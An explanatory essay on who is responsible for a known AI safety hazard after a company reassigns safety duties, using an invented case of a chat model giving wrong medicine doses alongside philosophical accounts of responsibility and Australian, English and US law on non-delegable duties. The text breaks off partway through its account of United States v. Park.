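# Who is responsible for a known AI hazard after safety duties are reassigned

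## What responsibility means, and what a reassignment changes

Companies that develop AI employ people to find out what their models do wrong and make sure someone deals with it. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as dangerous model behaviour. The risk is how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. A hazard is known once at least one person in the organisation has identified it and could describe it to others. Someone then normally has a duty to act on it.

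A reassignment is a company's formal decision to move a duty from one person or team (the former owner) to another (the new owner). It does not change how the model behaves. How it affects responsibility is harder to say, partly because "responsible" has several meanings, and people arguing about who is responsible for a hazard can switch between them without noticing.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm, and had moved senior staff to other teams. OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). A spokesperson said that the research leaders for these risks all report to the company's head of safety (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026).

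### An invented case

The people and events in this running example are invented. Ana's team finds that a chat model gives wrong medicine doses in 3% of long test conversations. Carla, an executive, dissolves the team and gives its work to three product teams. Ben, who is on one of those teams, is assigned the dose hazard. Ana moves to other work. Six weeks later, an engineer messages her to ask whether there is anything to worry about.

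The 3% measures the hazard under test. The risk also depends on how many real users have long conversations about medicines, how far off the doses are, and how many people act on them. Who is responsible for what depends on details like these and on others the case also leaves open, including whether Ana wrote down her findings, whether Ben read them, whether he can hold up a release, and whether any user has come to harm.

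### The senses of "responsible"

Discussions of responsibility usually start from a classification that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced in the 1960s with a story about a drunken sea captain. Karin Boxer reprints the story in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility* and labels each use of "responsible". The captain is responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He gets drunk every night and is responsible for the loss of the ship, though he always maintains that the winter storms were responsible. Doctors consider him responsible for his actions, the courts find him responsible, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. Hart distinguished four senses of the word, one of which divides into a legal and a moral kind.

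| Sense | In Hart's story | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The captain had to see to everyone's safety | Ben has the job of dealing with the dose hazard |
| Causal | His drinking led to the loss of the ship | Ben's delay contributes to a user taking a wrong dose |
| Legal liability | The courts found against him | A court orders the company to pay damages |
| Moral liability | He deserves blame for the deaths | Ben, Carla or Ana deserves blame |
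| Capacity | The doctors thought him sane | All three understand and control what they do |

Capacity is not in doubt for Ana, Ben or Carla, so the argument is about the other senses.

Hart used "role" loosely. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, he called each responsible for their part. He was less sure about very small duties. A soldier whose officer tells him to pick up one piece of litter has a duty, but hardly a responsibility. Hart's best guess was that the word applies to fairly complex duties that need care over a long period. The difference matters for Ben because Carla may have made him responsible for watching the dose hazard until it is gone, or she may only have sent him a ticket to close.

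A manager can take away a role in this sense, but Boxer argues that people also have a role that no manager assigns. She writes that any normal adult is a moral agent, with a lifelong responsibility for whether her own actions meet morality's requirements. If Boxer is right, Ana lost her assigned role when Carla dissolved the team but kept her role as a moral agent.

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI as turning each sense of responsibility into a question. For role-responsibility, the question is "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?" The difference in tense is easy to overlook when one person has held the job throughout, but after a reassignment the answers differ, because the duty was Ana's and is now Ben's.

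Causal responsibility is the broadest of the senses, and it doesn't establish who did wrong. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI and counts a person as causally responsible if what they did was a cause of the harm, whether or not it was the main one. Conduct passes this test if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. If a user takes a wrong dose, the model's error could pass the test, and so could Ben's failure to get it fixed or a careless reply from Ana to the engineer. Carla's decision could also pass if the old team would have fixed the problem in time.

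### Duty, blame and having to answer

A duty is what someone must do from now on, which philosophers often call forward-looking responsibility. Blame, or backward-looking responsibility, is what someone deserves for a harm that has already happened. People tend to infer that whoever had the duty is to blame for the harm.

In simple cases the inference works. Deborah Johnson, in *Responsibility*, gives the example of a bank's night guard who forgets to check that a door is locked, so a burglar gets in. The guard is to blame because he can understand and control what he does, he failed to do his job, and his failure was a cause of the loss. The example is simple because one person has the duty, the ability to lock the door, and the knowledge that doors need checking. Reorganisations can split these among several people.

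Porter and colleagues set stricter conditions for blame, which they call moral accountability. The person must have been a cause of the harm and have had a practical choice not to be. The person must not have acted in ignorance, and must have been reasonably able to foresee the consequences. The person must also have fallen short of either a moral duty or the care and respect that anyone may expect from anyone else. Holding a duty is therefore not enough to make someone blameworthy. If Carla's staff entered Ben's name beside the dose hazard in a spreadsheet that nobody showed him, he has the duty on paper, but it would be odd to blame him for ignoring something he had no reason to know about.

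Under the last condition, someone with no assigned role can also be blamed, because a person can fall short of a general standard of care without failing in any assigned duty. Porter and colleagues explicitly allow for this, since an organisation may have failed to make the necessary duty part of anybody's role. So "it was no longer my job" is relevant to whether Ana deserves blame, but it can't settle the question alone.

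Having to answer for a decision is another kind of responsibility. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, thinks that Hart paid too much attention to blame. Gardner treats a person's ability to explain herself, by justifying what she did or excusing it, as basic. Anyone affected can reasonably ask Carla why she dissolved the team, even if her reasons were excellent and no one was hurt. It is hard to see how a reassignment could transfer this kind of responsibility. Ben can report Carla's reasons, but he cannot answer for her decision as though he had made it. For the same reason, Ana must still answer for how she tested the model while the duty was hers, and for whatever she now writes back to the engineer.

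Legal liability has its own rules. Negligence is the most common ground for a civil claim over accidental harm in English-speaking countries. Porter and colleagues list its four elements: a duty of care to the person harmed, a breach of that duty, harm caused by the breach, and harm of the kind the duty was meant to prevent. An employer can also be liable for an employee's wrong. Under strict liability, as Johnson explains, a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. A court could therefore find Carla's company liable even if Ana, Ben and Carla had all behaved well.

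### Four ways to move safety work

In a reassignment, a duty passes from one person to another, as it did from Ana to Ben. Managers use much the same words for three other arrangements, which leave people with different responsibilities.

Delegation means giving someone a task while keeping authority over it. If Ana had kept the dose hazard and asked Ben to rerun the tests every week, she would have delegated the testing and remained the hazard's owner. Nursing has unusually explicit rules about this. Under the *Joint Statement on Delegation* from two American nursing bodies, the ANA and NCSBN, the nurse who delegates an activity keeps overall accountability for the patient, while the person who takes it on is responsible for that activity. The nurse may not delegate nursing judgement. A safety team might draw a similar line between running a test and deciding whether the result is acceptable.

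A company can also contract the work out to another firm. That firm then has contractual duties, but Porter and colleagues point out that people generally owe such duties only to the other parties to the contract. A user who took a wrong dose could not ordinarily rely on a testing contract between two companies, but might have a claim in negligence.

The remaining possibility is that an executive abolishes a team and names no successor. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a small case of this, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* retells. A philosophy department has promised to supervise a student's dissertation, but the two staff members who agreed to do it are no longer in the department, and none of the remaining staff will read it. Feinberg concludes that the department itself is at fault, because it made the promise and had no arrangement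 for keeping promises when people left. Philosophers dispute whether a group can be at fault over and above its members, but the example shows that a duty may outlast everyone who was carrying it out.

Carla named three teams as successors, which is better than naming none but still leaves room for mistakes. Safety engineers recognise several ways for role-responsibility to fail, and *What's my role?* (2024) mentions three: nobody has the duty, two parties both have it, or nobody has told the person who has it. Splitting one team's list among three others could produce any of these. A hazard that occurs only in long conversations about medicines might look like a health problem to one product team and a long-conversation problem to another.

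### Whether responsibility can be delegated

Management training commonly teaches that a manager can delegate authority but not responsibility. aCOWtancy's *Responsibility and Delegation*, a set of study notes for accountancy students, states the maxim in this form. LeadershipNow (2011) repeats it but adds that a leader can *assign* responsibility to a teammate. Course notes from WelTec, a New Zealand polytechnic, appear to contradict it by saying that responsibility can be delegated but accountability cannot. In the WelTec example, head office asks Josh to make sure that all staff have updated their contact details, and Josh asks his assistant Mike to get it done. Mike is now responsible for the task, but head office will still expect Josh to see that it happens.

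Most of this disagreement is about words. The accountancy notes use "responsibility" to mean ultimately answering for the result, which WelTec's notes call "accountability". Under either set of notes, Mike would do the job and Josh would answer to head office.

A definition from Google DeepMind seems to depart more seriously from what WelTec teaches its students, which is that nobody can hand over accountability. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes rules for handing tasks between people and AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also incorporates "transfer of authority, responsibility, accountability".

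The rest of the paper narrows the gap. Tomašev and colleagues describe a chain in which A gives a task to B, and B gives part of it to C. If C's work fails and A suffers a loss, A holds B liable under their agreement, and B then seeks recourse from C. C is now accountable to B, but B remains as accountable to A as before. Each handover in this chain therefore adds someone who must answer, although the word "transfer" suggests that something leaves one person and arrives at another. For chains too long for a user to reasonably check, Tomašev and colleagues suggest points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for renewed authority.

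Researchers disagree about whether a duty can be reassigned to an AI system. The framework is meant to cover AI delegatees as well as human ones. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but not moral or legal duties, and that it is illegitimate to talk of transferring moral duties to it. On their view, if Ben set an AI agent to watch for wrong doses, he would hand over a task but keep all of his duty.

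The maxim and the DeepMind definition, however, both concern a person who chooses to hand work on and still oversees or stands behind whoever receives it. In the invented case that person is Carla, who had authority over Ana's team and presumably has authority over Ben's. The maxim that responsibility cannot be delegated therefore applies to her. It doesn't apply to Ana, because someone took the duty from her; she did not delegate it. She also has no authority over Ben and perhaps no way of finding out what he has done. What she still owes needs a separate argument.

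### What may have moved

When Carla announced the change, four things may or may not have gone from Ana to Ben.

- Duty is the easiest to move by decision, because a decision gave it to Ana in the first place. On paper it is now Ben's. Whether it has really become his depends on further conditions, such as whether he knew what he was taking on and could do it.

- Authority is the power to act on the hazard, for instance by ordering a fix or delaying a release. Carla can grant it, but she can also hand over the duty and forget the authority. Cane (2016), in *Role Responsibility*, argues that role-responsibility in public institutions rests on authority and power rather than on a person's physical and mental capacities. If that holds for companies too, a Ben who can only file complaints has a much thinner responsibility than Ana had. His place in a product team may make this worse. An engineer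 should not have a task of delivering on time that conflicts with the duty to make the system safe, in the view of Porter and colleagues, and Ben may have just that combination.

- Knowledge does not leave the person who has it. Ana can tell Ben everything and still know it all herself, or she can leave without a word, in which case the new owner of a known hazard may not know of it. No announcement from Carla changes what is in anyone's head. Ana's knowledge does go out of date, though, and after six weeks she may not know whether the model still gives wrong doses. That is the state she is in when the engineer's message arrives.

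- Blame is not Carla's to give. It depends on what each person did, knew and could have done, and a reassignment cannot alter that for harm that happened earlier. If a user took a wrong dose while Ana was sitting on the test results, she deserves whatever blame she deserved before the team was gone. What Carla's decision can change is who might come to deserve blame for harm that happens later, and it can add Carla herself to the list.

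## When giving a duty to someone else moves responsibility

Carla cannot decide who will deserve blame for later harm, but handing over a duty can change who does. In *Responsibility Magnets and Shelters in Institutional Action*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig (2025) gives the example of a neighbour who promises to look after his cats while he is on a trip. If Ludwig chose the neighbour sensibly and the cats go hungry, the neighbour deserves the blame. By promising, the neighbour assured Ludwig that he could stop worrying about the cats.

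### How accepting a role moves blame

Ludwig applies the same idea to organisations. He limits his account to blame for harm that has happened, and to organisations whose members can reasonably expect one another to respect moral limits. He thinks knowingly joining an organisation whose leaders ignore morality is already blameworthy, so a junior role gives less protection from blame.

Ludwig sees an organisation as a group of people filling roles that exist because people accept that they do. Nobody could work as a safety lead if her colleagues did not treat her as one. An employee normally accepts a role by signing a contract, and he then holds it even if he signed insincerely or later loses interest. Colleagues plan on him doing the job, and people may be harmed if he doesn't. Ludwig argues that the duties of a role are therefore usually moral duties too, although something more urgent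 can override them.

Some people in roles are also proxies, who act in someone else's name. In Ludwig's main example, Adrian carefully chooses Blair and gives her power of attorney over his finances. She puts his savings into a protection racket without his knowledge. Adrian is legally the investor, but Ludwig blames only Blair. When she took the role, she signaled to Adrian that he could rely on her to act legally and morally, so he didn't need to examine every investment himself.

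Blair therefore took over the duty to look out for harm, and with it the blame for any harm she foresaw or should have foreseen. Ludwig calls a role like hers a responsibility magnet and a position like Adrian's a responsibility shelter. He suggests that Blair must look harder for harm than if the money were her own, because she is also risking Adrian's reputation. The more power a proxy has and the more people she represents, the harder she must look.

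He picks out four kinds of proxy role in organisations.

| Role | What its holder does | When its holder deserves blame | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Makes choices that bind the organisation | Her choice leads to harm that she should have foreseen | Carla dissolves the team |
| Oversight | Vets people for roles and monitors their work | She appoints someone plainly unfit, or misses failures that proper monitoring would have caught | Carla chooses Ben and checks on him |
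| Epistemic | Finds and analyses facts for other people's decisions | An error that she should have caught leads to a harmful decision | Ana's team tests the model |
| Compliance | Carries out decisions and policies | She breaks a sound policy, or carries out a decision that she should see is harmful | A release engineer follows Ben's instructions |

Ludwig considers only cases in which different people hold these roles, but Ben may hold several at once if he reruns the tests, decides what to do about the results and makes the change himself. Someone else has to oversee him because oversight requires an independent assessment.

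When a person in one of these roles does wrong, those who relied on her may have shelter from blame. Ludwig sets five conditions for someone who delegated the work:

1. She has authority over the person doing it.
2. She has directed that person responsibly.
3. She has a right to rely on that person to do it correctly.
4. She could not reasonably have known beforehand that the person would do something harmful or risky in the role.
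5. She neither learns nor could reasonably have known that the person has done so, or, once she becomes aware of it, she uses her authority as far as possible to prevent further harm.

For someone who carries out another person's decision, he sets three:

1. Her role is to comply with the direction she has received.
2. She has a right to rely on the person who gave it.
3. She has no information that makes it reasonably obvious that the task will cause or risk harm.

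Knowing about a danger can remove the protection from blame that comes from delegating a duty or following orders. Ludwig imagines a spokesperson, Drew, whose employer, Caden, has her make a claim that he knows is false and likely to lead to political violence. Drew has no way of knowing this, so Caden is to blame. She has no duty to investigate him, but if the danger were obvious to her, she could not defend herself by saying that she was only following orders. Similarly, if Adrian finds out about the racket in March and leaves Blair in charge, he is no longer protected from blame for the harm that continues after March.

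A known hazard affects the two lists differently. Suppose Carla has read Ana's report on the wrong doses. She does not lose the shelter just by knowing about them, because she appointed Ben to deal with them. She would lose it if she had reason to think that Ben was not dealing with them or would not. A release engineer who has read the same report is at greater risk of being held responsible. The last condition on his list concerns harm from the task itself, so he needs some reason to believe that Ben has dealt with the problem before he releases the model.

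If Carla gives the hazard to someone who isn't competent to handle it and has no reason to realise this, Ludwig blames whoever should have vetted him. Poor monitoring, by contrast, usually excuses nobody. If Ben knows what to do and neglects it, he can't defend himself by pointing out that Carla never checked.

### Passing a duty to a group

Ludwig writes about blame, while Collins and Lawford-Smith (2016), in *The Transfer of Duties*, ask how a person can do her duty by passing it to a group. They mean groups with a shared procedure for making decisions, especially states.

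They start with a poor community of a hundred people after an earthquake. Ten have lost everything they own. None of the other ninety can do much alone, but together they could provide for the ten until they recover. One of the ninety, Tui, has a duty to do what she can, and she can discharge it through a group in four steps:

1. She does what she can to bring about a group that is able to help the victims.
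2. She wills that the group help them on her behalf.
3. She communicates this to the group.
4. She does what she can to reach a reasonable belief that the group will in fact help them on her behalf.

The efforts in steps 1 and 4 need not come at a disproportionate cost to her.

Strictly speaking, the group acquires a new, larger duty rather than receiving Tui's. Her duty was only to do what one person could, because she could not have had a duty to do something beyond her powers. The group can do much more, and its duty has the same justification as hers, that the victims need help. The group discharges its duty by assigning roles, such as housing two victims or baking ten loaves, that would together be enough if everyone performed them. Each person must then use their role to see that the group succeeds, which can mean doing more than the assigned task. A baker may also have to motivate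 the others, or even do their jobs if they fail.

If Tui takes all four steps and the group then does nothing, she has still fulfilled her original duty, which was to take the steps. Collins and Lawford-Smith allow that she may acquire a new duty when she discovers the failure, but they mention this only in passing and do not work out how demanding the new duty would be. It is hard to deny that she has one, because the victims are still homeless and she now knows that no help is coming.

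She also can't take the steps once and then forget about them. Collins and Lawford-Smith describe people who rely on a state as discharging their duties repeatedly, by continuing to check that the state is doing what they rely on it to do. For a citizen worried about climate change, it might be enough to follow the political news, or simply to trust the state where that is reasonable.

They distinguish giving a duty to someone else from a duty that disappears because someone else has solved the problem. If a rich stranger rehoused the victims before Tui had done anything, Tui would have nothing left to do, but she could not claim to have done her duty.

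### How far the account fits two employees

Ana did not pass her duty to Ben the way Tui passes hers to the group. Ben is one person, and Ana never intended him to act on her behalf.

The account fits better if the company takes the place of Tui's group. The company has a duty to protect its users from wrong doses. It gave Ana a role in meeting that duty and later gave the role to Ben. On this reading, the company's duty has not moved, and Carla has only changed which employee works on it.

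We can judge Carla's decision by whether the roles she hands out would together be enough to deal with the hazard if everyone performed them. Suppose she asks Ben to watch for wrong doses but gives nobody the power to delay a release. Ben could do everything she asked and the company could still ship a dangerous model. The fault would then lie in how she divided the work.

Collins and Lawford-Smith also discuss contracting out, which is closer to an arrangement between two parties. A state might hire a private military company to help it fight a just war. The company then has its own duty, and the state fulfils its duty by making the contract and keeping its side of it. An employee who arranges for a colleague to take over a task does much the same, and her side may include handing over the test results. But a state can't contract out every duty. Australia had a duty to apologise to Aboriginal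 people for taking children from their families, and an apology from anyone else would not have fulfilled it. Some legal duties can't be transferred either.

Ludwig's account needs less adjustment because Adrian and Blair are already two individuals. It still requires one person to rely on another, which fits Carla better than Ana.

### Four versions of Carla and Ben

In the simplest version, Carla tells Ben about the wrong doses, he agrees to deal with them, and he has the power to delay a release. Under both accounts, the duty is then his. Suppose he does nothing, and a user takes a wrong dose in the third week. Carla learns in the fourth week that Ben has not started, and a second user takes a wrong dose in the sixth. Ben deserves blame for both injuries. Carla is protected from blame for the first if she chose and instructed Ben properly, but not for the second if she did nothing after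 learning that he had not started.

Suppose Carla told Ben about the job but he never accepted it. If he replied that he had no time, he gave her no assurance, and she has no right to rely on him. Refusing could still be a failure in his role if his contract already commits him to work of this kind. If he said nothing, it is less clear whether he became responsible. Ludwig leaves open whether responsibility moves only by a promise or agreement, perhaps a tacit one, or also when both people know that one is relying on the other and the other lets it happen. Ben's silence would make him responsible under the second rule, but perhaps not under the first. Carla could avoid the problem by asking him for a yes or a no.

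In a third version, nobody tells Ben. If Carla's staff only put his name in a spreadsheet, he hasn't agreed to anything. Collins and Lawford-Smith's third step, communication, is missing, and Carla can hardly say that she directed Ben responsibly. He is blameless unless his ignorance is his own fault, as it might be if he left a message from her unopened for six weeks. The result is different if Carla puts Ben in charge of medical answers without mentioning the 3% finding. He has then accepted responsibility for the area, and whether he deserves blame depends on whether a careful person in his position would have found the problem. If Ana's report was in his new team's shared folder, he probably should have found it.

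Finally, Ben may know about the job and accept it without having the power to do it. On Collins and Lawford-Smith's account, what a duty requires depends on what its holder can do. If Ben can only file complaints, his duty is to file clear complaints promptly and to tell Carla that they will not be enough. She cannot make him responsible for stopping a release just by writing it into his job description.

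Computer scientists who model delegation disagree about whether this last version counts as delegation. Pacheco and Santos require the delegator to hand over all the resources that the task needs. Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, consider this too restrictive, partly because it assumes that the delegator knows what those resources are. Their objection seems right for most of what Ben needs. Carla doesn't have to give him a set of tests, for example, if he can write one. But he can't give himself the authority to delay a release, and without it he has a duty to report the hazard but no way to contain it.

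### Whether responsibility is a fixed quantity

Ben may gain responsibility for the dose hazard without Carla losing the same amount. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) instead assumes that total responsibility is fixed, and builds this into a formula for chains of AI agents that pass work to one another. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

Each handover has a delegation degree between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of decision authority that goes with the work. At 0, the agent that receives the work can only make a recommendation. At 1, it acts without review. In a chain of k agents with delegation degrees a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₖ, the accountability weight of agent j is

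wⱼ = a₁ × a₂ × … × aⱼ × (1 − aⱼ₊₁).

Agent j's weight is the authority that reaches it multiplied by the fraction it keeps. The last agent keeps everything that reaches it, so its weight is a₁ × a₂ × … × aₖ.

The weights in Sun's formula sum to the first delegation degree, a₁. Sun says they sum to 1, but the proof contains a slip. Each weight except the last is the product of the degrees up to aⱼ minus the product up to aⱼ₊₁, so adding all the weights cancels every term except a₁. The sum is 1 only if the original delegator kept no authority. Counting the original delegator too, with a share of 1 − a₁, repairs the formula.

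Suppose Carla passes authority over the dose hazard to Ben with a degree of 0.9, and Ben passes it to a colleague with a degree of 0.8.

| Person | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | 1 − 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Ben | 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) | 0.18 |
| Colleague | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |

Without Carla's share, the total would be 0.90. Longer chains divide responsibility into smaller shares. After ten handovers at 0.9 each, the last person would have a share of about 0.35, the original delegator 0.10, and everyone else at most 0.09.

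These numbers could help an auditor work out who had authority over a decision. They are a poor guide to blame because they don't reflect what anyone knew. If Carla gave Ben all her authority, her share would be 0 even if she knew he planned to ignore the hazard. A tester who could only make recommendations would also have a share of 0, but Ludwig would blame her if her careless findings led to harm.

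Ludwig thinks that one person's blame for a harm does not reduce another's. In his example, ten men beat someone to death, and every man's blows were necessary. Each is fully responsible for the death, not for a tenth of it. Recruiting nine helpers does not make a murderer less guilty. Division of labour in an organisation may mean that many members deserve no blame at all, but those who do deserve it still deserve it in full. If a board makes a harmful decision by consensus, each member is as blameworthy as a sole decision-maker would have been. When an employee and his overseer are both at fault, Ludwig writes, "the blame due to each is not thereby lessened".

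Someone who appoints an unfit person deserves more blame if the appointment looked very dangerous than if it looked slightly unwise. The degree of blame depends on the appointer's own conduct, so Carla can't reduce hers by showing that Ben behaved worse.

Norman and Reed reach a compatible result by logic. In a simplified version of their notation, S(x, A) means that x is responsible for bringing about A. One of their axioms is

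S(x, S(y, A)) → S(x, A).

Under one axiom, if x is responsible for y's being responsible for A, then x is also responsible for A. This follows a legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. Under another axiom, S(x, A) → A, x can be responsible for A only if A actually happens. This axiom also implies that y is responsible for A in the first case. If Carla has Ben fix the model and Ben has a colleague do it, applying the axioms twice makes all three fully responsible for the fix. But because of the second axiom, the logic cannot express who should have made a fix that never happened, which is often the important question about a neglected hazard.

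People in a chain may also be responsible for different things. Norman and Reed give the example of a psychiatric consultant who releases a patient, who then goes home and murders his family. Under one version of their axiom, the consultant is responsible for making the murders possible, and under a stronger version he could be responsible for the murders themselves. Norman and Reed argue against adopting the stronger version in general, and note that culpability under the weaker one would depend on what the consultant could foresee. Similarly, Carla might be responsible for leaving users exposed to wrong doses without being responsible for a particular wrong answer that Ben saw and ignored.

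A fixed total makes more sense for compensation. If a wrong dose costs a user £10,000, each pound one party pays reduces what the others owe by a pound. Ludwig separates this kind of responsibility from blame, and points out that a person may have to make restitution for harm done in her name even if she did nothing wrong.

### Many hands and the organisation itself

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson argued for judging each official's own contribution and taking excuses such as ignorance and compulsion seriously. He opposed blaming the group as a whole or automatically blaming whoever is at the top.

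Carla's decision to split the work among three product teams creates a small version of this problem. Norman and Reed analyse a similar case, in which Alice and John are told to make sure that at least one of them prepares a presentation. If this means only that either Alice or John is responsible, and neither does it, nobody can hold John in particular to account. Norman and Reed therefore prefer a stronger definition, under which Alice and John are each responsible for seeing that at least one of them does the work. If Carla tells the three teams that one of them should deal with the dose hazard, the stronger definition requires every team to find out whether another has taken it on.

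Some philosophers would also blame the company itself. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit argues that corporations are conversable agents, meaning roughly that others can reason with them and hold them to what they say. He concludes that it is fitting to hold corporations responsible for their actions, as it is for any conversable agent. In an earlier paper, *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), he wrote that to be responsible, an agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to act on its judgement. He thinks an organised group can meet all three conditions.

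His case rests partly on an idea he developed with the philosopher Christian List, that a group can reach a judgement its members do not share. For example, Carla's company might release a model only if wrong doses are rare enough, the on-screen warning works, and a delay would hurt users. A three-person committee votes on each condition.

| | Rare enough? | Warning works? | Delay would hurt? | Own conclusion |
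|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Don't release |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Don't release |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Don't release |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Don't release |

If the committee decides each question by majority and then applies the policy, it releases the model, even though every member would have held it back. If a user takes a wrong dose, each member can truthfully say that the release went against his own judgement. Pettit worries that if we blamed only individuals, organisations could do harm that nobody answered for, and people would have an incentive to set them up that way.

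Ludwig counts Pettit among several philosophers who believe that an institution can be to blame when none of its members is, and he thinks their arguments fail. In his view, an institution is a group of people in roles, not an agent in its own right. He still blames the company in one of his examples, where a chief executive recklessly decides to drill for oil beside a park with sensitive wetlands and there is a spill. The company is to blame because she acted in its name, but Ludwig treats saying so as a first step that directs attention to the people whose roles contributed to the harm. Staff who reasonably trusted her may deserve no blame. In the committee's case, he could ask whether any member saw where the votes were leading and said nothing, and who designed the voting procedure.

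Collins and Lawford-Smith show that a position between these is possible. They too assume that a group is just individuals arranged in a certain way, but hold that it can have duties.

The dispute matters most when every individual has a good excuse. Suppose Ana wrote a clear report, Carla confirmed that every hazard had an owner, and Ben accepted the job. Then an unforeseeable fault in new ticketing software deleted the entry while Ben was on sick leave, and his stand-in never learned of it. Pettit's view allows us to blame the company if a user is harmed. Ludwig sets such cases aside, but remarks that once somebody identifies such a gap, the members may have a forward-looking responsibility to correct it. An employee who discovers the deletion may therefore have to act on it even if nobody deserves blame for it.

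## What the organisation and its leaders remain liable for

Courts convict companies and order them to pay damages, whatever philosophers conclude about corporate blame. Lawmakers and judges have therefore had to decide who holds a safety duty after its original holder passes the work to someone else, and they have mostly left it with the original holder.

### A duty that nobody can transfer

Under section 14 of Australia's *Work Health and Safety Act 2011*, nobody can transfer a duty to another person. Section 15 allows one person to hold several duties. Section 16 allows several people to hold the same duty and requires each of them to meet it in full, even if the others are working on it too. A company that puts a second person in charge of a hazard therefore adds a duty holder without releasing the first.

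Each duty holder must act to the extent that it can influence and control the matter. Section 16 also counts the control that the holder would have had without an agreement giving it up, so signing control away does not reduce the duty. According to Safe Work Australia, the national policy body for workplace safety, any contract term meant to transfer or reduce a duty is invalid. Duty holders can still divide tasks among themselves to avoid duplicating work, and section 46 requires them to consult one another and coordinate.

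Businesses, officers and workers have different duties under the Act. A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its workers are safe and that its work does not put other people at risk. Its officers, roughly its directors and most senior managers, must exercise due diligence to ensure that it meets this duty. This includes taking reasonable steps to ensure that the business has a process for receiving information about hazards and responding in time, and to check that people use it. A court may convict an officer even if it has not convicted the business. Workers must take reasonable care that nothing they do or fail to do at work harms anyone else.

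If the Act governed Carla's company and Carla counted as an officer, the company, Carla and Ana would all have duties before and after the reorganisation. Ana's duty of care comes from being a worker, so Carla could not remove it by dissolving the safety team. But Carla did remove most of Ana's control over the model, so less can reasonably be expected of Ana.

These duties do not require anyone to guarantee that nobody will get hurt. A court decides what is reasonably practicable by weighing the likelihood and severity of the harm against the available precautions and their cost. Under section 18, it also considers what the duty holder knew, or ought reasonably to have known, about the hazard. If Ana's report was lost in the reorganisation, the company would struggle to claim it did not know about a hazard its own testers had found.

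### Handing over the work but keeping the duty

English law reaches a similar result only in some cases. People are normally liable in negligence for their own carelessness, and employers are also liable for the carelessness of their employees (vicarious liability). Neither rule makes a company liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor it chose sensibly. But a company with a non-delegable duty must make sure that whoever does the work does it carefully, and is liable if they don't.

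The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson and suffered a serious brain injury. She alleged that the swimming teacher and the lifeguard had been negligent. A contractor had supplied both, and neither was an employee of the council responsible for the school. Two lower courts struck out her claim that the council owed her a non-delegable duty. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed them, as the UKSC Blog reported, and left the facts for a later trial.

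Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, set out five features that such cases have in common:

1. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection.
2. The two already have a relationship that places the claimant in the defendant's custody or care, and from which a court can infer a positive duty to protect her.
3. The claimant has no control over how the defendant performs that duty.
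4. The defendant has delegated part of the duty to a third party, along with the custody or care that goes with it.
5. The third party was negligent in performing that very function, and not in some side matter.

Lord Sumption accepted that a defendant can usually delegate the work, but the duty remains the defendant's. He was also anxious to keep the exception narrow, so a dangerous activity is not enough by itself to meet his test. Similarly, a school is not liable for a careless taxi driver if its duty was only to arrange the taxi.

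He drew partly on older cases about employers. In 1937 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that a mine owner had a personal duty to provide a safe system of work. Lord Macmillan said that an owner with no technical training had to leave technical management to somebody qualified, but could not escape liability just by proving that he had appointed a competent person. This is harsher than Ludwig's account, in which a delegator who chooses well and has no reason for doubt is protected from blame. But the mine owner was liable whether or not anyone blamed him, so an injured miner could claim against him no matter who had made the mistake.

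If a user takes a wrong dose because an employee was negligent, the company would be vicariously liable whether that employee was Ana or Ben. If the company had instead hired an outside firm to deal with the dose hazard, the user would have to show that the company had itself been careless, perhaps in choosing the firm, or that it owed a non-delegable duty. The non-delegable duty argument would probably fail, because an adult who types a question into a chat model is not in the company's custody or care. A hospital inpatient is in the hospital's care, so a hospital that relied on the model to set doses would be much closer to the cases Lord Sumption had in mind.

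### Executives who relied on other people

Some laws also make executives personally liable. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a company president's conviction over rodents in a warehouse, even though he had delegated the cleaning to others.

Park ran Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. He assigned sanitation to what he called "dependable subordinates". In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about insanitary conditions at the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 FDA inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to him again. Park spoke to his vice-president for legal affairs, who told him the head of the Baltimore division was investigating and would put things right. Park later testified that he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. The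 inspectors returned in March 1972 and found that conditions had improved, but they still found food contaminated by rodents. A jury convicted Park on all five counts, and the court fined him $50 for each.

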